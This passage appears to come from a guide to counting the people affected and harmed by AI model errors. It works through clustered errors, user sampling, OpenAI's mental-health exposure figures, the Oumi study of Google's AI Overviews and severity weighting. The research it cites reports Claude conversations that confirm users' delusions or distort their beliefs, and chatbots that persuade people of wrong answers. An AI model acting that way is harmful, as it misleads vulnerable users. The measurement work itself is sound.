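Real usage can differ greatly from what the even-use formula assumes. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* examined the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 and found that 18% of their 68,879 Google searches (about 77 per person) produced an AI-written summary. If everyone had searched equally often, and each search had had the same 18% chance of producing a summary, practically all 900 would have seen one during the month, but only 58% did. Some of them must have searched much less than others. The kind of search also mattered, with a summary appearing for 8% of searches of one or two words and 53% of those with ten or more.

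### When the errors keep reaching the same people

Errors can also be concentrated among a small share of users. Suppose everyone sends five messages, and all the assistant's errors occur in replies to the tenth of its users who take several medicines. These 200,000 people send a million messages and receive all 114,000 bad replies, so their error rate is 11.4%. About 91,000 of them are affected.

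This is not far below the first estimate of 111,000, but the risk to each person is very different. Under the first estimate, every user has a 5.6% chance of an error each week, whereas here a tenth of users have a 45% chance and the others have none. A company that published only the total would hide this difference from the high-risk users, who most need to know about it.

The count drops much further if the same user gets the same mistake repeatedly. For example, an assistant that has the wrong interaction warning for a drug may give it every time a particular user asks. If all five replies to each affected user were bad, only 22,800 people would be affected.

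| How the 114,000 errors fall | Affected users |
|---|---|
| Everyone sends five messages, and errors are scattered | 111,000 |
| 5% of users send 62 messages each, and errors are scattered | 94,000 |
| Everyone sends five messages, and errors fall on a tenth of users | 91,000 |
| 5% of users send 62 messages each and receive all the errors | 68,000 |
| Everyone sends five messages, and affected users get five bad replies | 22,800 |

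The company can avoid choosing among these assumptions by sampling users instead of replies, because a confidence interval computed from a random sample of users is valid however the errors cluster. It draws 1,000 users at random, and its pharmacists read every reply the assistant gave them that week, about 5,000 replies or 167 hours of work. If 56 of these users received at least one error, an estimated 5.6% of all users did, with a 95% interval of 4.3% to 7.2%, or 87,000 to 144,000 people.

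The company has to draw its sample from a list of users. If it drew messages at random and looked up who had sent them, a person with 62 messages would be 31 times as likely to be picked as a person with two.

The model grader can't replace the pharmacists here, because its false alarms accumulate over a user's replies. It flags 3.0% of replies, and two-thirds of those flags are wrong. If each user sends five messages, about 283,000 users would have at least one flagged reply, two and a half times the number actually affected. Among people who send 62 messages, 85% would have at least one.

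### Why weekly counts of people can't be multiplied by 52

If traffic and the error rate stay the same, the assistant sends about 5.9 million bad replies a year (52 × 114,000). Multiplying the weekly number of affected users by 52 gives 5.8 million, almost three times the number of people who use the assistant in a week. This figure counts a person once for every week in which they receive an error.

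The true number depends on who comes back and on whether the errors follow them:

| Who uses the assistant over the year | People affected in the year |
|---|---|
| The same 2 million every week, with scattered errors | 1.9 million |
| The same 2 million every week, with all errors among the same tenth | 200,000 |
| 2 million different people every week | 5.8 million |

The first and third rows have identical weekly counts, so weekly reports could not distinguish them. The company would have to link each account's records across weeks and count each account once, or sample from everyone who used the assistant during the year. Privacy rules may prevent this, as they did in Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude.

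The number of accounts only approximates the number of users, because a family may share one account and one person may have separate accounts for work and home.

### Signs of psychosis and mania among ChatGPT's users

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Raicu notes in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million. 0.07% of 800 million is 560,000 people.

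Gizmodo made the same calculation for messages. Users send 18 billion a week, and 0.01% of that is 1.8 million, or about three for each of the 560,000 people. The flagged messages are evidently concentrated among fewer people than chance would produce, as one would expect of people in a crisis. The average user sends 22 or 23 messages a week, so flagged messages scattered at random would have come from almost 1.8 million people. The degree of concentration is uncertain because the published 0.01% could have been rounded from anything between 0.005% and 0.015%, which would mean about 1.5 to 5 messages per person.

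OpenAI gave user-level figures for two other situations. The last column applies the same shares to a newer count of 900 million weekly users, from OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026).

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | At 800 million users | At 900 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 630,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,200,000 | 1,350,000 |
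| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,200,000 | 1,350,000 |

The last column is an extrapolation, since the shares date from October 2025 and the mix of users may have changed along with their number.

The rows can't be added up because some users show signs of more than one kind of risk. With 800 million users, the total could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if the groups overlap completely, to almost 3 million, if they don't overlap at all. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* says that "millions of people" send messages each week that suggest emotional dependence or plans for self-harm. Those two groups total 2.4 million people if they don't overlap, but fewer than 2 million if more than 400,000 people are in both. Multiplying the weekly figure of 560,000 by 52 would not give the number of people who show signs of psychosis or mania in a year,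 because someone whose episode lasts for several weeks would be counted in each of them.

False alarms affect shares of users more than shares of messages, which is also why the model grader was unsuitable for counting people. If OpenAI's software judged messages one at a time and wrongly flagged one in 100,000, it would wrongly flag about 180,000 users a week, a third of the published estimate.

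All the figures in the table are exposure rates. They count people in a situation where a bad reply would be dangerous, and some or most of them may have received a good one. The number of failures needs a further factor:

failures = exposed messages × failure rate in those messages

OpenAI did not publish the last factor, the rate of replies that fall short of its standard. It reported only that an update to GPT-5 had reduced this rate by an estimated 65% for both mental-health emergencies and suicide and self-harm, and by about 80% for emotional reliance. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5%, which would leave 63,000 bad replies a week among the 1.8 million messages, or a fall from 1% to 0.35%, which would leave 6,300.

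OpenAI's test scores can't be used to estimate how many of the 1.8 million messages received a failing response. The updated model failed to meet the standard in 8% of more than 1,000 mental-health conversations, which would equal 144,000 failures if the same rate applied to those messages. However, the test conversations were deliberately difficult, and OpenAI's system card addendum includes the company's usual warning about applying such rates to production. The improvement was also larger in the test, where the failure rate fell by 89%, from 73% to 8%, compared with an estimated 65% reduction in real use.

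Williams and colleagues later reported absolute rates in OpenAI's work on deployment simulation, including 5.6 unsafe self-harm replies per 100,000 for GPT-5 in production. OpenAI estimated that 50 in every 100,000 messages contained indicators of suicidal thoughts. Dividing the first figure by the second suggests that roughly one such message in nine received an unsafe reply, but this is a very rough guess because the two figures cover different traffic and use different definitions. A grader that wrongly flagged one reply in 20,000 could also account for nearly all of the 5.6.

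Raicu quotes Steven Adler, who led safety research projects at OpenAI until late 2024, warning that AI companies tend to publish information suggesting they are "on top of mental health impacts". A percentage reduction without the starting rate fits that description, though publishing the exposure rates gave outsiders more information than they had before.

### Wrong answers in Google's AI Overviews

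The most widely repeated count of AI errors in 2026 concerned AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google has placed above many of its search results since 2024. The New York Times asked an AI start-up, Oumi, to measure how often these summaries are wrong. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, The Star's reprint of the newspaper's article, describes a test with 4,326 searches taken from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions. In October 2025, when Google used its Gemini 2 model for the most complex questions, 85% of the answers were correct. In February 2026, after the change to Gemini 3, 91% were correct.

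One question was when Bob Marley's home became a museum. The overview gave 1987 instead of 1986. It linked to a Facebook post without the date, a travel blog with an inexact date, and a Wikipedia article that gave both years.

Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, and the article concluded that it provides "tens of millions" of erroneous answers every hour. The calculation is the first of the two formulas with one more factor:

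wrong answers = searches × share that show an overview × error rate of the overviews

Five trillion searches a year is about 571 million an hour. If every search showed an overview and 9% of the overviews were wrong, there would be 51 million wrong answers an hour. But many searches show no overview. *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) assumes that half of searches show one, which gives 225 billion wrong answers a year, or 616 million a day.

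#### How many searches show an overview

Measurements of the share of searches that return an AI overview range from about 14% to 52%. Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, ran 5,000 queries representative of real users in December 2025 and got an overview for 51.5%. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026 and got one for 13.7%. Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* reports figures from two web-analytics firms, 43% from Similarweb and 48% from Semrush.

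| Basis for the share | Searches with an overview | Wrong answers an hour, if 9% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Every search | 100% | 51 million |
| Grossman and colleagues, representative queries | 51.5% | 26 million |
| Semrush | 48% | 25 million |
| Similarweb | 43% | 22 million |
| Pew Research Center, US adults in March 2025 | 18% | 9 million |
| Xu and colleagues, trending queries | 13.7% | 7 million |

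The estimates differ mostly because the studies used different kinds of searches. More than half of the trending queries were about sports, which people often type as one or two names. Xu and colleagues got an overview for 64.7% of queries phrased as questions and for 9.5% of the others. Grossman and colleagues also tried trending queries and got overviews for only 8.1%. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) submitted 3,611 health questions in September 2026 and got overviews for 96.4%. The Pew figure dates from when overviews were less common.

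The calculation needs the share of all searches that show an overview, counting repeated searches each time, and none of these figures is quite that. When Xu and colleagues counted each repeated query only once, their figure rose from 13.7% to 16.0%, so lists of distinct queries probably overstate the share somewhat. A share of 40 to 50% still seems the most plausible for 2026. "Tens of millions" would then be right if 9% of the overviews people see are wrong.

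#### How far the 9% can be trusted

The 9% error rate for Gemini 3 overviews comes from only 1,609 of the 4,326 searches. *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) explains that Oumi left out questions for which no overview appeared after several attempts, and those whose cited passages its software could not locate. Of the 1,609 answers it assessed, 137 were wrong, or 8.5%. Sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of 7% to 10%, but that interval does not account for the missing questions, which make up nearly two-thirds of the total, and nobody knows how Google did on them.

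The improvement from 85% to 91% is also less certain than it looks. Only 158 questions had usable answers from both rounds. On those, the share answered correctly rose from 89% to 94%, so wrong answers fell from about 17 to about 9. If those 9 questions were all among the 17 missed in the first round, chance would be an unlikely explanation. But if the two versions failed on entirely different questions, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in eight.

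Google called the study seriously flawed. It said that SimpleQA contains wrong answers, that Oumi used one AI to grade another, and that the questions do not reflect what people search for.

On the first point, Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about 3 percentage points of their scores on a version that Google has checked. But when the measured error rate is 9%, a difference of 3 points would be a third of it.

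Google's second objection, according to *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (Ortiz, 2026), was that Oumi had used its own model, HallOumi, to assess accuracy. This was partly misdirected, because Webb reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 compared each overview with the known correct answer, while an advanced version of HallOumi checked whether the cited pages supported it. Comparing an answer with a known one is fairly easy for a grader, but if GPT-5 marked 2% of correct answers as wrong and caught every wrong one, the true error rate would be 6.6% instead of 8.5%. Oumi's staff checked a small sample of the verdicts by hand, but Webb gives the resulting error rates only for HallOumi.

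Google's third objection is the most serious one for counting errors. OpenAI's question writers kept a question in SimpleQA only if it had a single indisputable answer, the answer would not change over time, and the question had caused at least one of OpenAI's older models to invent something. Ortiz quotes Maarten Sap, who studies language processing at Carnegie Mellon University, as calling the objection "somewhat valid". The 91% may be a good estimate of accuracy on questions like SimpleQA's, but most searches are not questions of that kind.

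The selection of questions could bias the count in either direction. Choosing questions that other models had got wrong makes the test harder than ordinary searching. But OpenAI designed the test for models without internet access, as The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out, and a search engine can look up the answers. The rule that answers must not change also excludes recent news, where overviews can fail badly. The New York Times article opens with a man who asked when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died and read that there were no credible reports of his death.

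Suppose that a tenth of overviews answer questions as hard as SimpleQA's, and that 9% of those overviews and 2% of the rest are wrong. The overall error rate is then 2.7%. With overviews on half of all searches, Google would give about 8 million wrong answers an hour, instead of 26 million at a 9% error rate. The 2% is invented, and measuring the real rate would require a random sample of real searches. Google has such samples but has not published an error rate from them. It has published an error rate for Gemini 3 working alone, which was wrong 28% of the time in Google's own test. Google says that overviews do better because they draw on search results.

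For some subjects the rate may be well above 9%. Agnoli and colleagues graded overviews against criteria that physicians wrote for each health question. Some criteria described a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews graded against such a criterion contained the claim. These questions also came from a benchmark, and many were longer than a typical search.

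The definition of an error matters as much here as it did for the medicines assistant. Oumi counted an overview as correct if it answered the question, whatever else it contained. Of the 1,609 overviews, 39% were both correct and fully supported by the pages they cited. Counting the other 61% as errors would multiply the hourly count by seven. The New York Times reported that the share of correct answers that lacked full support rose from 37% to 56% between the two rounds. Webb's figures show that these are percentages of all 158 answers in the comparison, so the share among correct answers rose from about 42% to 60%.

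#### From wrong answers to people

Neither the New York Times nor Oumi estimated how many people receive the wrong answers. Agnoli and colleagues put the audience for overviews at 2.5 billion people a month. If half of Google's searches show an overview, that is about 83 overviews per person per month. By the even-use formula, a 9% error rate would mean that practically all 2.5 billion people receive at least one wrong answer that month, and a 1% error rate would mean that 1.4 billion do.

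Pew's data give reason to doubt both results, since the same formula predicted that nearly all of the 900 adults would see an overview, but 42% saw none. Some people often ask Google long questions, while others mainly use it to find a website whose name they already know. A usable count of affected people would require the number of overviews each person sees and the error rate for the kinds of questions that person asks, and only Google has the records to calculate it.

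## From affected users to harm

About 111,000 people a week receive at least one bad reply from the medicines assistant, if all users are equally active. Most of them are not harmed. For example, someone who reads that their pink tablets should be white will probably take them anyway. A bad reply usually hurts a user only if they miss the error, act on it and end up worse off.

### Multiplying the steps

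If A is the number of affected users, the expected number harmed is

H = A × P(unnoticed) × P(acted on | unnoticed) × P(worse off | acted on)

The vertical bar means "given", so each probability applies only to the people who remain after the previous step. In the pharmacists' first sample, a quarter of the errors were level 2, meaning temporary harm or a less effective treatment. At that share, about 28,000 users a week receive a level 2 error. Suppose another 1,000 receive a level 3 error, which could cause lasting injury or death. Level 1 errors are unlikely to cause physical harm, so the calculation leaves them out. Every percentage in this table is invented.

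| Step | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Receive the error | 28,000 | 1,000 |
| Don't notice it | 80%, or 22,400 | 50%, or 500 |
| Act on it | 50%, or 11,200 | 40%, or 200 |
| End up worse off | 10%, or 1,120 | 25%, or 50 |

The total is 1,170 people, about 1% of affected users. In the table, the assumed share of users who notice an error is higher for level 3, because a tenfold dose might mean swallowing ten tablets at once.

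The uncertainties in these steps multiply too. Suppose the company knows only that 50 to 90% of users miss a level 2 error, that 30 to 70% of those act on it, and that 5 to 20% of those end up worse off. The number harmed at level 2 could be anywhere from 210 to about 3,500. That range spans a factor of 17, compared with about four for the 95% interval for the number of affected users.

"Acting" includes doing nothing, as when a reply misses signs of an overdose and the user stays at home. The formula also omits people who suspect an error but follow the advice anyway. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews studies of how people use AI advice and separates scepticism, verification and reliance for this reason. It found that nearly all the studies measured reliance, but few measured scepticism directly.

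The step from affected users to harm is the least studied. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* mentions a ChatGPT user who went to hospital with bromide poisoning after following advice on cutting down salt. The case shows that such harm can happen, but not how often. A review from October 2026, *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, found far more studies of chatbots' accuracy than of clinical harm, and little direct evidence on delayed treatment, hospital stays or deaths.

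### Do people notice wrong answers?

In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people to judge 15 short chatbot exchanges about health. Five contained advice that the researchers considered wrong, though no clinician checked their labels. Participants rated the wrong advice as accurate 23% of the time and were neutral another 19% of the time. The share who rated it as accurate ranged from 11% for heartburn to 36% for a headache with disturbed vision. Participants also rejected the accurate advice 14% of the time.

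These participants knew they were judging accuracy, and people who just want to know whether to take a tablet are probably less alert. The study also had no comparison with clinicians' advice. An older experiment, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), included one. Its participants rated inaccurate AI answers about as highly as doctors' answers, so laypeople may find it hard to judge medical advice from any source.

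Users may not learn to rely less on a bad assistant unless they find out when it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with chatbots that argued for an assigned answer. In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. They came to rely on an always-right chatbot 67% of the time and an always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the always-wrong chatbot persuaded participants 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the always-right one.

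The 48% is a poor estimate of everyday errors because the questions were hard (students in a separate group answered only 47% correctly on their own) and an ordinary assistant isn't instructed to defend a wrong answer. The effect of feedback is more relevant, because users asking about medicines rarely get any. For example, someone who takes an antibiotic with milk and recovers slowly is unlikely to suspect that the milk was the reason.

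General warnings do little to help. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which medical students followed diagnostic advice about equally often whether or not they saw the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes. In the studies they review, links to sources work better because they make checking easier, but a link can also make a wrong answer more convincing.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians made 736 decisions on dermatology questions. They answered each question alone, then saw an AI answer with citations and could change their own. In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians gave up their correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought a citation supported the AI's answer, and in 2 of the 25 where they saw no support. The gap is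 large, but the physicians judged for themselves whether the citations supported the answer, so the comparison doesn't prove that the citations changed their minds.

### Do people act on the advice?

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial in which 2,302 UK adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the advice groups said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. Among people who had discussed health, 73.0% said they had followed it. Even when the advice was high-stakes, more than 60% reported following it.

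These are participants' own reports. Nearly all the advice was sound, and software removed potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them, so the trial could not measure how often people follow bad advice. Those replies made up 0.09% of the chatbot's messages but would have reached 22 participants, or 0.96% of them.

Researchers can measure reliance on errors in a laboratory by planting some. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that put plausible misinformation into a model's responses and checked whether it reached participants' finished work. The medicines company could run a similar test with invented patients, but it couldn't send wrong doses to real patients.

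People can also make poor decisions when the model can produce the right answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home. Each participant read a medical scenario, named the conditions that might explain it and chose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

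Given the full scenarios, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times theirs. Overall, participants chose the right course of action about 43% of the time, with no significant difference between the groups.

Information was lost both from user to model and from model to user. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out relevant details. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but users often left it out of their final answers. The models also made mistakes. Two users described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and one was told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

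The models in this trial are old, and newer ones may ask better questions. But a company that graded replies only against what the user typed would miss some of these failures. If a user doesn't mention being pregnant, the medicines assistant can give a reply that meets the written standard and still leads to harm.

### Signs of harm in Claude conversations

Real conversations contain some evidence of what users did next. Sharma and colleagues looked for what they call disempowerment in 1.5 million Claude conversations from consumer accounts between 12 and 19 December 2025. They also examined thumbs-up ratings. By their definition, a conversation disempowers a user if it makes their beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less their own, or their actions less consistent with their values.

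Most of the study concerns disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation could have this effect. In severe cases, Claude confirmed a delusion or a user handed over decisions in many areas of life. Anthropic gives these approximate rates:

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
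| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Another Claude model rated the conversations. More than 95% of its ratings were within one severity level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. If it wrongly rated one in 20 moderate cases of belief distortion as severe, those mistakes would make up about a quarter of the cases rated severe.

The researchers also searched for signs that the distortion had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had drafted. They found such signs for beliefs in about 720 conversations (0.048%, 95% interval 0.045 to 0.052%) and for actions in about 270 (0.018%, 0.016 to 0.021%). They found none for value judgements.

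Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably a lower bound. They could not see what people did after closing the chat, and someone who regretted sending a message might never have returned to say so. Most users who had adopted a false belief still held it, so they would not have expressed regret. The researchers also could not directly observe users' values or track users across conversations. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the same people would have found similar encouragement from a friend or an internet forum.

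### What users would have relied on instead

Whether an error leaves someone worse off depends on what they would have done without the assistant. A user who would have phoned a pharmacist loses more from a wrong reply than one who would have guessed.

Suppose that, without the medicines assistant, 1,500 of its users would be harmed in a week by misread leaflets, bad search results and guesses. Suppose also that 300 of them are among the 1,170 users who are harmed when the assistant is available. The assistant then causes 870 injuries and prevents 1,200, for a net reduction of 330. All these numbers are invented. The company could find some of the 870 injuries in its logs, but the 1,200 people who avoided an injury would look like any other satisfied users.

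A randomized trial would measure only the net effect. It might find harm at a rate of 1,170 a week in the group with the assistant and 1,500 in the group without it, but each person is in only one group, so nobody could tell how many would have been harmed with or without the assistant. The assistant might cause no injuries and prevent 330 a week, or cause 1,170 and prevent 1,500. Chanda and colleagues could separate the two effects because every physician answered each question both without and with the AI. With the AI, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong, raising accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

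The result also depends on the comparison. Luettgau and colleagues found no lasting improvement in well-being from personal advice given by AI, but they compared it with a chat about hobbies, not with advice from a doctor or friend. AI can improve decisions in some settings. In *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), the Behavioural Insights Team randomly assigned 3,793 UK and US adults to one of three kinds of AI support or to none. AI support reduced some common biases in judgement, but the effect depended on the AI's design and the bias.

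### Do benefits to some cancel injuries to others?

If each decision in the physicians' study had concerned a different patient, 17% of patients would have received a wrong answer with the AI, compared with 29% without it. Judged by net effect, the AI is clearly worth using, and a patient who didn't know which group they would fall into would want the doctor to have it. Withdrawing it to protect the 23 patients would bring back mistakes for the 110, who have just as strong a claim to a correct diagnosis.

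The 23 could reply that they would have been fine with the doctor alone. The benefit to other people doesn't reduce their injuries, and nobody asked them to accept the trade. The subtraction also gives every reversal equal weight, when one missed melanoma could do more harm than many corrected rashes prevent. A single wrong answer can also create legal responsibility. Blanchard and colleagues describe *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

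A favourable net effect would justify using the system, but not leaving it unchanged if the company could prevent the injuries without losing the benefits. Physicians who gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one usually thought a citation supported it, so better checks on citations might prevent many of these reversals. Net effect seems the better guide to whether the medicines company should offer its assistant at all. The count of injuries matters more for deciding what the company has to fix and whom it might owe compensation.

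### Groups behind the average

The people who benefit and the people who are injured may also belong to different groups. Suppose a tenth of the messages to the medicines assistant are in languages it handles less well, and it gets 4% of those wrong and about 0.82% of the rest, for an overall error rate of 1.14%. If a new version raises the error rate in those languages to 5% but lowers it to 0.6% elsewhere, the overall rate improves to 1.04%, while people writing in those languages receive a quarter more errors.

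A small random sample would probably not reveal the decline. Of 1,000 replies, about 100 would be in the less-supported languages, and four errors among them would give a 95% interval of 1.6 to 9.8%. The company would need to oversample those languages, as it did with dosage questions. The later steps may be unequal too, because a user who can't read the leaflet in the local language is less likely to notice a wrong dose.

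*Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review from September 2026, reports that chatbots' health answers were generally more accurate and complete in English than in Chinese. In the October 2026 test of voting information, questions in Spanish went unanswered more than twice as often as the same questions in English. Neither result shows how much more often Chinese or Spanish speakers come to harm than English speakers.

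Other averages hide differences in users' expertise, the subject they ask about, or their trust in chatbots. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI suggestions significantly improved the diagnoses of less-experienced physicians but not those of specialists. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe disempowerment potential in about 8% of Claude conversations about relationships and lifestyle, 5% of those about health, and under 1% of those about software. Software made up about 40% of use, so the overall rate is a poor estimate for someone who mainly asks Claude about their marriage. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that when a chatbot was wrong, people who trusted chatbots more gave fewer correct answers.

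### Weighting errors by severity

An overall error rate also treats a wrong tablet colour and a tenfold dose as equal. The October 2026 review of medical misinformation cites a study of oral cancer in which two chatbots made the right referral decision about 90% of the time but failed to refer some high-risk cases. A company can give serious errors more influence by multiplying the number at each level, n_s, by a weight, w_s, and adding the results:

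W = Σ_s w_s · n_s

Suppose a rival assistant with the same traffic makes fewer errors in total but more at level 3.

| | Current assistant | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 errors a week | 84,500 | 60,000 |
| Level 2 errors a week | 28,500 | 25,000 |
| Level 3 errors a week | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Total with equal weights | 114,000 | 88,000 |
| Total with weights of 1, 10 and 100 | 469,500 | 610,000 |

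The rival makes 23% fewer errors, but its weighted total is 30% higher. If a level 2 error counts for 10 level 1 errors, the rival's total is higher whenever a level 3 error counts for more than about 30 level 1 errors. If level 1 errors count for nothing, its total is higher whenever a level 3 error counts for more than 1.75 level 2 errors.

Any set of weights implies that enough minor errors are as bad as one grave error. Weights of 1 and 100 make a hundred wrong tablet colours equivalent to one dose that could kill. Many people would reject that equivalence at any ratio. The weights also treat all errors at the same level as equal, even if one damages a kidney and another causes a death. If the weights are meant to reflect actual harm, they should account for how often people notice each kind of error and how often they act on it. A dangerous but absurd instruction may injure fewer people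 than a plausible one that is less dangerous.

The company should choose its weights before it sees the results, because it could otherwise pick weights that favour its own product. It should also publish the counts at each level, so that a patients' association with different priorities can apply its own weights.

Weighting makes the comparison less precise because the rarest errors count most. In random samples of 10,000 replies from each assistant, the company would expect one level 3 error from its own and three from the rival. About 22% of the time, its own assistant would have at least as many as the rival by chance. To compare the two reliably, the company would need the two-stage sampling it uses for other rare errors.
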